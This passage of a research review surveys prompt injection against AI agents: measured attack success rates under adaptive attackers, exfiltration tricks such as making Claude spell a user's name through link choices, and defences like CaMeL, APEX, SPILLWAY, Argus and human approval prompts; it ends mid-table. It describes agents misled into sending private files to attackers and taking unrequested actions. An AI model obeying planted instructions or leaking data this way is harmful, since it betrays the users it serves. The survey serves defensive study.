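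The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on a model from 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, so the gap between the predicted and measured rates widens with more attempts. More than a third of the scenarios resisted all hundred attempts, but attacks on the others were almost certain to succeed, so the lower measured rates should not be taken as reassurance.

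A fixed set of attacks also can't show how hard it would be to write a new one that works, and no formula can correct for this. The benchmark's 15 attempts are texts that people wrote earlier, mostly for other models, whereas a real attacker would read each response and revise the next attempt accordingly. The benchmark is still useful for measuring how well a model resists existing attacks, because some attackers reuse them.

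### What happens when the attacker adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Some attacks used the model's internals to improve the attack text, some used reinforcement learning or random search, and others relied on people to guide the search. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

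Some of these attackers had access to the model's internals, which an outsider attacking a commercial product would lack. But the original evaluations tested the defences only against attackers who did not adapt to them, which is why so many defences looked nearly perfect.

Google had reached a similar conclusion about its own tests, arguing in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. In one of its methods, an attacking model proposes text to plant, the target returns a score for how close the text came to working, and the attacker uses the score to improve the text. The text has to work across many conversations, because the attacker doesn't know what the user has said.

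Anthropic tests coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade learns by attacking earlier Claude models in 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then runs it unchanged against the newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. In 2026, Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. All the models used extended reasoning. "Probes" are Anthropic's filters, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

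| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios breached with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The clearest case is Opus 5, where replacing the older attacker with a stronger one raised the attack success rate from under 3% to over 90% in the same scenarios. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but worse against the stronger one.

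Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 by the stronger version of Shade came when Opus 4.8 was answering in its place, as it did for about 64% of requests. Roughly nine in ten attacks on those requests succeeded. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.8 had succeeded in only one of 1,653 runs. The switch to Opus 4.8 was meant to prevent misuse of Fable 5.1's hacking skills, but it left users more exposed to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact, but the product page for Fable 5.2 still lists Opus 4.8 as the usual fallback for flagged security requests.

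Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests from the stronger attacker, and none of the attacks succeeded. This result is impressive but not a fair test of the model alone, because the security classifier had already removed the requests it rated most suspicious and Shade had been trained against earlier models. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might do better.

The probes removed about 80% of the successful attacks on Opus 5, but only 19% of those on Sonnet 5. Perhaps attacks subtle enough to mislead Sonnet 5 also got past the probes. Whatever the reason, multiplying a model's failure rate by a filter's success rate with another model is not a safe way to predict how the model and filter will do together.

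Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive because real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up the agent, and because repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are reasonable, but an attacker can buy the same coding agent, practise on it in private and send the victim only the text that worked.

VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack in a coding test, even after 200 attempts. In computer use, where the agent controls a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. When Shade attacked Fable 5.1 in computer use in September, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded.

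Coding therefore now looks dangerous and computer use looks safe, the reverse of the earlier results. Better models probably account for much of the improvement in computer use. But Anthropic reported results from a stronger version of Shade only for coding, so the low attack success rate in computer use may partly be because nobody has yet built an equally good attacker for it.

### Browser agents with and without safeguards

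The strongest results come from agents that use a web browser. Anthropic tested its models in 110 environments that it had kept out of training, with ten attempts in each. The safeguard was auto mode, a setting that combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios breached | Successful attempts with auto mode | Scenarios breached |
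|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

The fallback models again accounted for most of the failures, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1. The rates without safeguards don't apply to actual use, because Claude Cowork, the application tested, always runs the probes. Anthropic also reports that all the successful attacks were in scenarios where they could do little harm.

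Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is a good result, but even if the attempts were independent, it would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in 370. More importantly, this was another fixed set of attacks. The attackers had developed their texts against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and Anthropic then reused them on the newer ones. The texts had never been used against auto mode, so nobody had adjusted them to get past it.

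### Will prompt injection ever be solved?

When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, some people thought it had nearly solved prompt injection in browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a test of 129 scenarios in which no attack succeeded with auto mode on and 3.7% succeeded without it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, was most excited by the model's resistance to prompt injection and called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post that Willison quoted.

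Others doubt that a complete solution is possible, including David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who contrasted prompt injection with SQL injection in December 2025. The same month, according to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Cherny and David C can both be right, because Cherny was describing how often attacks fail and David C was describing whether anyone can guarantee that they will. Training has clearly made models harder to mislead. RAISED, GPT-Red and auto mode each make the correct response more likely, but none of them gives a model a fixed boundary between instructions and data.

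A low failure rate is often good enough without a guarantee when failures are accidental. People accept small failure rates in cars and medicines because nobody is aiming those failures at the weakest point, but an attacker looks for that point. Anthropic points out that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes, and it could mislead every agent that summarises it. The best text an attacker can find therefore matters more than the average one, and Dziemian and colleagues showed that texts that beat a strong model often work on other models too.

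The coding results therefore give good reason to distrust the test behind the claim that browser injection is nearly solved. Opus 5 also looked secure in coding until Gray Swan trained a better attacker. A convincing browser test would likewise need an attacker that had practised against the current model with auto mode switched on. If that attacker kept failing over many thousands of attempts, it would be fair to call browser injection nearly solved for that product, at least until someone built a better attacker.

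## How can a system limit what a misled agent is able to do?

Training and filters cannot guarantee that an agent will ignore planted text, so a developer can assume it will sometimes be misled and design the surrounding software to limit the harm. Many of these safeguards are ordinary code, which applies the same rule however an attacker words an email. Their main drawback is that they also block some of the work the user wanted.

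### Three abilities that are dangerous together

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an attacker could use an agent to steal data if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and has a way to send data out. The mail assistant meets all three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison gives this advice to users because they combine tools from different companies, and no single company can make the combination safe.

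Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

The "changes state" property covers deleting files and making payments, which the trifecta leaves out. If an agent needs all three properties, Meta wants it to work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

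Both rules exclude many of the agents people most want. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads new mail from various senders, searches the inbox for context and sends replies, so it needs A, B and C. This assistant is dangerous, as the rule implies, but the only safeguard the rule provides for building one is human supervision.

Two properties can also be enough to cause harm, although Meta's diagram labels every pair "Safe". An agent with A and B but not C can still give its user a false summary. An agent with A and C that reads strangers' messages and posts on a company's public account could publish a false announcement without access to private data. Meta could reply that the account is a sensitive system, but then most agents that can change anything important would have B as well as C, and the rule would forbid nearly all of them to read outside text.

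The rule has another gap because it applies to each session separately. An agent with lasting memory could save a planted instruction in a session without private data, then act on it in a later session that has private data but no new outside text. Each session would satisfy the rule unless the developer counted the agent's memory as an untrustworthy input.

Some people at Anthropic think better models and filters may make such restrictions unnecessary. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, in which none of 720 attacks across 72 scenarios succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. An Anthropic employee said the company's post should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

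Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could recognise a malicious package if a project's documentation presented it as a normal part of running the tests. Even if the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about one in 240. Willison decided to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

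### Limits on access and outgoing connections

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that passwords and tokens don't achieve this by themselves, because a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorized to take there. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little from them.

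A program can also narrow an agent's access for each task. With a tool filter, a model reads the user's request and chooses the tools the task needs before the agent reads anything from outside. *APEX* (2026) tested a tool filter on AgentDojo. The filter cut the attack success rate from 17.0% to 0.2%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 88.7% to 21.7%. The drop was much smaller in *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used a different model and combined a tool filter with markers around outside text. Its agent completed 77.5% of tasks, compared with 80.0% when undefended. The number of tasks lost therefore depends heavily on how well the model predicts which tools it will need.

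If the user asks the assistant to email a lease, even a good tool filter must let it send email, so the filter can't stop planted text from changing the recipient.

Sandboxes have a similar limit. A sandbox restricts which files a program can open and which computers it can contact. If it allows outgoing mail, a misled agent can still send private data in a plausible email, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. The sandbox can block the mail service altogether, but it can't distinguish a legitimate email from one that leaks private data.

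Some products focus on outgoing connections, because Willison and others consider them the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict. OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode on personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but planted text can still reach the model and make its answers wrong. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described the mode as a tool for people at elevated risk, who may accept losing some features. Willison liked it because no model decides which requests to allow, but he also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

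A list of permitted addresses works only if attackers can't receive data at any of them. Researchers found exceptions in several products:

- Claude Cowork permitted connections to Anthropic's own API, where an attacker with an account could collect uploaded files.
- The default list in Google's Antigravity code editor included a public service that anyone can use to record incoming requests.
- Salesforce's list included a domain that had expired, and the researchers registered it themselves.

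Claude's chat application had a stricter rule, but it also had a gap. Its web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name by choosing which links to follow. The rule allowed each address, but the order in which Claude visited them revealed the name. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opens.

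### How CaMeL handles the mail assistant

CaMeL tries to make an agent safe without removing any of its three abilities. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on an idea from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023).

Willison's pattern divides the work between two models. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. A privileged model plans the task and can call tools, but it never receives outside text or the quarantined model's output. It refers to that output by a label, such as "summary 1".

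Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in this design. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send their signed lease to the address in their landlord's last email. The quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the email could make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then follow the privileged model's plan exactly but send the lease to the attacker.

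CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a program that tracks where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates this with a short piece of code. A version for the lease would look roughly like this:

```
email   = get_last_email(contact="landlord")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address", email, type=EmailAddress)
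lease   = find_file("signed lease")
send_email(to=address, attachment=lease)
```

The privileged model writes this plan from the user's request alone, before any tool has run. It uses a restricted version of Python, a language that models already write well.

A separate program, the interpreter, then carries out the plan one line at a time. It fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, which must return text formatted as an email address. The email's text never goes back to the privileged model, so a planted instruction can't add a fifth line to the plan.

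The interpreter also labels every value with its sources and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, explains. The address came from the email, so its label lists the email as a source. The lease's label might allow only the user and the landlord to read it.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool's name, the arguments and their labels against a policy, and makes the call only if the policy allows it. In Willison's example, the assistant must ask the user before sending mail to anyone who isn't on a trusted list. If planted text has replaced the landlord's address with a stranger's, the new address won't be on the list, so the interpreter will stop and ask the user before sending the lease.

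This partly implements Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, because the interpreter, unlike an ordinary agent, records where each value came from.

The division can also protect the user's privacy. Finding an address is easier than writing a plan, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that runs the privileged model would then see the user's request but none of their mail.

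### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add steps to the plan, and that a value taken from outside text can't reach a tool call unless the policy allows it. These guarantees hold however persuasive the text is, because the model that writes the plan never reads it. But they depend on the interpreter being free of errors and on someone writing the right policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some features of Python make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language.

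The guarantee does not cover whether the content is true. If the user asks for a summary of a hostile email, the quarantined model may write a misleading one, and the policy would not block it. CaMeL does better against forged data, such as a false sender address in the body of a message. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) report in *SPILLWAY* that such forgeries defeated most of the defences tested, but not CaMeL under a strict policy.

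Debenedetti and colleagues say they haven't fully solved prompt injection. Users have to define and maintain the policies, and they may start approving everything if the system asks for approval too often.

They also say that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies the design to systems of several agents, describes the resulting drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest. Other researchers have since run CaMeL with newer models and got less consistent results. One test in the table, from *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026), used agents that run real commands on a Linux computer.

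| Test | Agent's model | Tasks completed without an attack, undefended and with CaMeL | Attack success rate, undefended and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, in *APEX* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.7% and 76.3% | 17.0% and 1.1% |
| AgentDojo with poisoned arguments, in the AuthorityFlow study | Qwen3.6-27B | 90.3% and 43.8% | 93.1% and 0.7% |
| Sample of AgentDojo, by Chen and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% and 30.0% | 13.3% and 0% |
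| Linux commands, by Kashyap and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 98.4% and 77.0% | 97.3% and 45.2% |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in all three studies, but it reduced the share of tasks completed by between 12 and 50 percentage points, depending on the study. The reduction probably varies partly because the privileged model has to write a working program without seeing any of the data, and some models do this better than others. Differences between the researchers' versions of CaMeL may also contribute.

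The 30% result needs careful reading because some of the CaMeL agent's security seems to have come from doing very little. Chen and colleagues also counted the attacked runs in which the agent made any call that could change something, such as sending a message, whether or not the user had asked for it. With CaMeL there were none, so the agent seems to have made none of the changes that users legitimately requested in those runs. It also used almost five times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

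CaMeL did much worse with Linux commands, where it let through nearly half of the attacks. Useful policies are harder to write for a command line, a single tool that can do almost anything, than for a mail assistant's tools, which each do one thing. In addition, 15 of the 126 scenarios put the attack in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design.

### FIDES and the design patterns

Microsoft's FIDES also labels data, but it doesn't need a complete plan at the start (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). The agent chooses one step at a time, as usual, while FIDES tracks whether untrusted data has entered the agent's context. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as ensuring that untrusted data can't trigger high-privilege actions.

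With FIDES, the mail assistant could check the user's calendar before deciding what to do next, which is harder with a fixed plan. But once it had read a stranger's email, all its later decisions would count as untrusted, and a strict policy would stop it from sending the lease. FIDES can delay this by storing the email outside the context and giving the model only a reference to it, much like Willison's labels.

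A developer building for one narrow purpose may need neither system. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 authors from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. The paper sets aside agents that can do any task and describes several restricted designs, including the dual LLM pattern. In the strictest design, the model turns the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the result. In a looser one, the model chooses all its tool calls before it reads any outside text, so planted text can affect what a message contains but can't add another call.

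These patterns are easier to build than CaMeL because the developer can work out in advance what the application will never need to do. A customer service agent that only looks up delivery dates can use the strictest pattern without losing any functionality, but the mail assistant can't, because users expect it to read their mail and act on it.

### Checks at the point of action

Adding CaMeL to an existing agent requires rebuilding the software that runs it. Three systems from October and November 2026 leave the agent's normal loop in place and check each action just before it takes effect.

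#### SPILLWAY: checking where an action goes

SPILLWAY checks the destination of an action, such as the recipient of an email or a payment. Lim and colleagues noticed that tools usually return such information in separate fields, such as the sender field of an email. An attacker's instructions typically arrive in free text, such as the email's body. SPILLWAY therefore allows a destination if the user named it or a tool returned it in a separate field. It refuses an address that appears only in the body.

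That would also block some legitimate requests, such as sending a report to an address in the user's meeting notes, so a language model reviews certain refusals and can reverse them. Before the agent reads a tool result, another set of fixed rules removes text that looks like planted instructions. The reviewing model can't approve a destination from the removed text. Lim and colleagues found this restriction necessary because without it, the reviewer approved a payment to the attacker when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

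They tested SPILLWAY on AgentDojo with three older or smaller models. The attack success rate fell from 30.5% to zero in 2,847 attacks, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 54.0% to 52.2%. All the attacks used AgentDojo's standard wording, and one of SPILLWAY's rules removes that exact wording. The result doesn't depend entirely on this rule, because no attack succeeded on the one model where they tested the destination check without it.

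SPILLWAY has not been tested against an attacker who adapts to it. Lim and colleagues replayed texts that automated attackers had developed earlier. One set, from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 56.8% of cases without a defence and in 0.6% with SPILLWAY. An attacker who could see SPILLWAY's refusals might succeed more often.

The mail assistant's destination check also accepts the address of a stranger who sends an email, because it is a real address in the sender field. If planted text persuaded the assistant to send that stranger a private file, the check alone would allow it. Lim and colleagues tried a version of AgentDojo in which the attacker was the sender, but only one of those attacks worked even on the undefended agent, so the test provides little evidence about this risk.

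#### APEX: checking what the user authorised

Before the agent reads any outside text, APEX turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and specifies how the agent may determine each argument, not just the destination. For the lease, the contract might permit the agent to send one email, with the lease attached, to the address in the landlord's contact entry. Unlike CaMeL's plan, the contract doesn't fix the order of the steps.

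When the agent proposes an action, APEX checks whether APEX can independently work out the same values from the contract and the tools' results. It also plants decoys, such as a unique code in place of an address in a stranger's email. If the agent later tries to send a message to that code, it must have taken the recipient from that email, so APEX blocks the message and tries to continue the task without the suspect information.

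On AgentDojo, APEX cut the attack success rate from 17.0% to zero. When there was no attack, the agent completed 86.6% of tasks with APEX and 88.7% without it. No attacks succeeded on four of the five other benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the fifth.

APEX was also tested against three kinds of automated attack designed to get past defences. In one test, on cases from the ASB benchmark, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 41.0% to 86.3% against the undefended agent and from 10.8% to 26.3% against CaMeL, while the rate against APEX stayed at zero. CaMeL's failures don't necessarily contradict its guarantee, because ASB adds the attacker's tools to the agent's list and CaMeL assumes that its tools can be trusted.

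This is better evidence than a replay, though the tests covered only selected cases. Judging by the percentages, the smallest test had 44 cases, and zero successes in 44 is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 7%. No published study has yet had skilled people attack APEX, and such people broke many earlier defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

#### Argus: checking what the computer does

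Kashyap and colleagues put their checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file or connect to another computer, so the checks apply however an attack is worded. Their system, Argus, determines from the user's request which files and addresses the request covers. It then monitors the agent and every program the agent starts.

Suppose the user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent reads a planted instruction to upload a password file. Argus records that a program has read a sensitive file and tracks the data to the program that tries to send it. It holds the connection while it checks the request, using a language model for unclear cases. If the request fails the check, Argus stops only that program, so the agent can continue working on the test.

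In tests with four models, Argus lowered the average attack success rate from 54.5% to 25.9%, while the share of tasks the agents completed fell by less than one percentage point. The reduction in attack success varied widely by model, from 97.3% to 38.9% for GPT-5.1 and from 8.1% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. The GPT-5.1 figures may not be fully comparable, because they appear to be based on 111 scenarios without Argus and 126 with it.

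Argus did well against attacks that involved something conspicuous, such as running an unfamiliar command, but poorly when the harmful action looked like normal work. With every model except Opus 4.7, fewer than half of the attacks through web pages, files and search results failed. With one model, GLM-5.2, Argus also raised an alarm in 27.9% of harmless runs.

Kashyap and colleagues included 15 scenarios in which planted text told the agent to shut Argus down, and none of these attacks succeeded. Only six other scenarios tested attacks aimed at Argus's rules, which is too few to show how well Argus would resist an attacker who had studied it.

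#### Choosing between them

| System | What it checks | Attack success rate, without and with it | Tasks completed without an attack, without and with it | Attackers who adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPILLWAY | Destination of a tool call | 30.5% and 0% | 54.0% and 52.2% | None, only replayed attacks |
| APEX | Tool call and the source of its arguments | 17.0% and 0% | 88.7% and 86.6% | Three automated attacks on selected cases |
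| Argus | Files, programs and connections | 54.5% and 25.9% | 98.4% and 97.8% | Six scenarios aimed at its rules |

The rows come from different tests and models, so they don't show that APEX is safer than Argus. The two also suit different agents. At the kernel level, an email to the landlord and one to a stranger may both appear as a connection to the same mail service, so the mail assistant needs a check on the tool call. When a coding agent installs a malicious package, the tool call may look normal, and the harm comes from what the package does afterwards, which Argus can observe and the other two can't.

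### What happens when defences are combined

If each check misses different attacks, using several seems sensible. Chen and colleagues tested this idea with 13 defences in 66 arrangements, most of them combining two to four, across more than 26,000 runs.

One combination of four defenses marked outside text, cleaned it in two ways and checked each tool call against the user's task. No standard attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 tasks when there was no attack. With just markers and a tool filter, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed nearly as many tasks as the undefended agent.

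The larger combination was no safer against an attacker who knew about it. When Chen and colleagues wrote attacks for each combination, both let through 8% of them. An automated search also needed at most five attempts to get past each of the three combinations it tried. The attack texts it found often looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing details.

Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the 38 task failures with the four defences to the defences interfering with each other, and only 6 to a single defence. In one case, a defence added marker characters to a file's ID, and the agent then asked for a file that didn't exist. In another combination, one defence reworded the user's request, so the agent posted a slightly different message from the one the user had dictated.

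Some of this can be fixed. When Chen and colleagues kept a record of where the cleaned text had come from, the four-defence combination completed 35% of tasks instead of 5%, and standard attacks still never succeeded. They turned such fixes into 11 rules and gave them to Codex, which used them to repair six combinations that had not been used to create the rules. The agents then completed 87.2% of tasks under attack, compared with 71.9% when Codex had only the source code.

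These results count more against stacking defences that rewrite the same text than against layers in general. The 13 defences mostly filter or modify what the model reads. A kernel check doesn't alter that text, so it should interfere less with a check on tool calls, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that combination. The pairs they tested that combined a text defence with a limit on tools or actions let through 1.7% of attacks on average, compared with 7.1% for pairs of text defences. This supports choosing layers that work in different ways.

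### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The main objection to limiting an agent in advance is that users often want it to act on something it hasn't read yet. A user might ask a mail assistant to do whatever their landlord asks in an email, or a programmer might ask a coding agent to follow a project's set-up file. In these cases the request doesn't contain enough information for a complete plan, and the instructions the agent needs arrive by the same route as an attack would.

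Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences and concluded that 34 can't support such tasks without human help. They also argue that common benchmarks hide this problem, because a defence can ignore all outside instructions and still score well on a test where the user has fully specified every task.

They distinguish five ways in which a task can depend on what the agent reads:

- The user names the tool for the next step.
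- The agent takes a value, such as an account number, from a tool result.
- The agent does one thing or another depending on a result.
- The agent calculates something from a result, such as the lowest price.
- The user tells the agent to follow instructions in a file or message.

The objection is strongest for the last of these, because when the user leaves the decision to an email, there is nothing to put in the program. Wang and colleagues class CaMeL among the defences that can't handle these tasks, but a program can contain a condition or a calculation, so CaMeL should be able to handle much of the rest. An attacker could still use a false weather report to make the program cancel a trip, but could not make it take an action that is in neither branch.

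Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI and tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini. Some defences stopped almost all attempts to make the agent use a different tool. They were much less effective against attacks that changed a value, a condition or a calculation, because the agent was allowed to make the resulting tool call. With Progent, which enforces limits on tool use, the agent completed fewer than 30% of tasks even without an attack, although Wang and colleagues had counted Progent among the seven defences that can support such tasks. They tested neither FIDES, which is also among the seven, nor CaMeL, so the case against fixed plans relies more on reasoning about the design than on measurements.

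Filters do not solve the problem either. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes 8,400 work emails in pairs that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, that clause claimed authority for a request. A widely used filter, Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Whether a claim of authority is genuine depends on facts outside the email, such as who the sender is and what the user has agreed to.

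One response is to check the reasons for an action as well as the action itself. *ARGUS* (2026), which is unrelated to the kernel system of the same name, proposes checking whether the whole chain of reasons behind each step is harmless. This lets an agent use what it reads, but it requires judging whether the reasons are good, and fixed rules were attractive because they avoided that judgement. AuthorityFlow does something similar for individual tool-call arguments, checking whether the user's task gave a source the authority to supply the value.

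Tests of SPILLWAY provide some evidence that a fixed check can handle part of the problem. Lim and colleagues tested it on AgentDyn, where many tasks require the agent to send something to a recipient it finds in a tool result. No attack redirected an action to the attacker, and the agent completed an average of 44.8% of tasks under attack. ROPE, a rival defence that first decides which sources each task may use, completed 38.5%. But an agent that looks up a recipient in a message depends on that message much less than one that has to follow its instructions.

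The APEX paper concedes that its contracts can't fully express a request such as carrying out the to-do items in an email. It suggests that the user set limits on who may instruct the agent and which actions those instructions may cover, and approve any change to the limits. The landlord's email could then lead the assistant to send a signed lease, but not to pay a deposit unless the user agreed. An attacker who controlled the landlord's account could still ask for anything within those limits.

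## When does asking a person for approval help?

Some of these safeguards, including CaMeL and Meta's Agents Rule of Two, leave a decision to a person when their own rules don't settle it. This works only if the person can see what the agent is about to do and is still paying attention. In two tests described below, people approved between 24% and 86% of the harmful actions they saw.

### What an approval request has to show

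If the mail assistant asks only "Send email?" and the user clicks yes, the user hasn't approved any particular email. For the lease, the approval prompt should show the action, the exact address, the attached file and where the request to send it came from. The user might then see that the address came from the body of a stranger's message and not from the contact list. The software should take these details from the tool call itself, because a misled model may describe the call wrongly. It should also tie the approval to that call and ask again if the address changes after the click.

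Sometimes seeing the full call isn't enough for a person to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

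Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge such requests, with 20 people seeing each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
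| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The last two screens contained the same facts, and the difference between them could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, each screen led to 7 harmful approvals out of 30. Real users would probably do worse than these volunteers, because few of the requests they see are harmful and they have less reason to be suspicious.

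### Do people notice that an agent has been misled?

With an approval request, the user at least knows that there is something to decide. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice a misled agent while they are busy with a task. They compromised an agent, had 303 participants use it for jobs such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs or answering email, and then asked them whether anything had seemed unusual.

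With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% of people noticed a problem and 2.7% could say what was wrong. When an alert interrupted the work at the suspicious output, 25% noticed a problem and 17.2% could say what it was. The alert helped most where checking was easy. The share who noticed rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task.

The exact rates are uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. An alert of this kind also depends on software flagging the output as suspicious, and that software could stop the action instead. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, which they took as a sign of a careful system.

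### Approving every call

In theory, users have the most control when the agent asks them to approve every tool call. Claude Code worked roughly this way for most of its history, with exceptions for harmless commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

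A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same announcement describes an experiment that gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

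Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue if people who click quickly answer more prompts. But even at the early rate of 17%, testers let about five out of six dangerous commands through.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and concern what the user wants, which may be why people read them.

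### Asking only about consequential calls

A developer can reduce the number of approval prompts by letting routine calls run and asking only about those that could do damage. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, where it can work freely and needs permission only to reach something outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use. That figure doesn't show whether people judged the remaining prompts any better.

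Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested that more directly with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

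| Who decides | Average prompts | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
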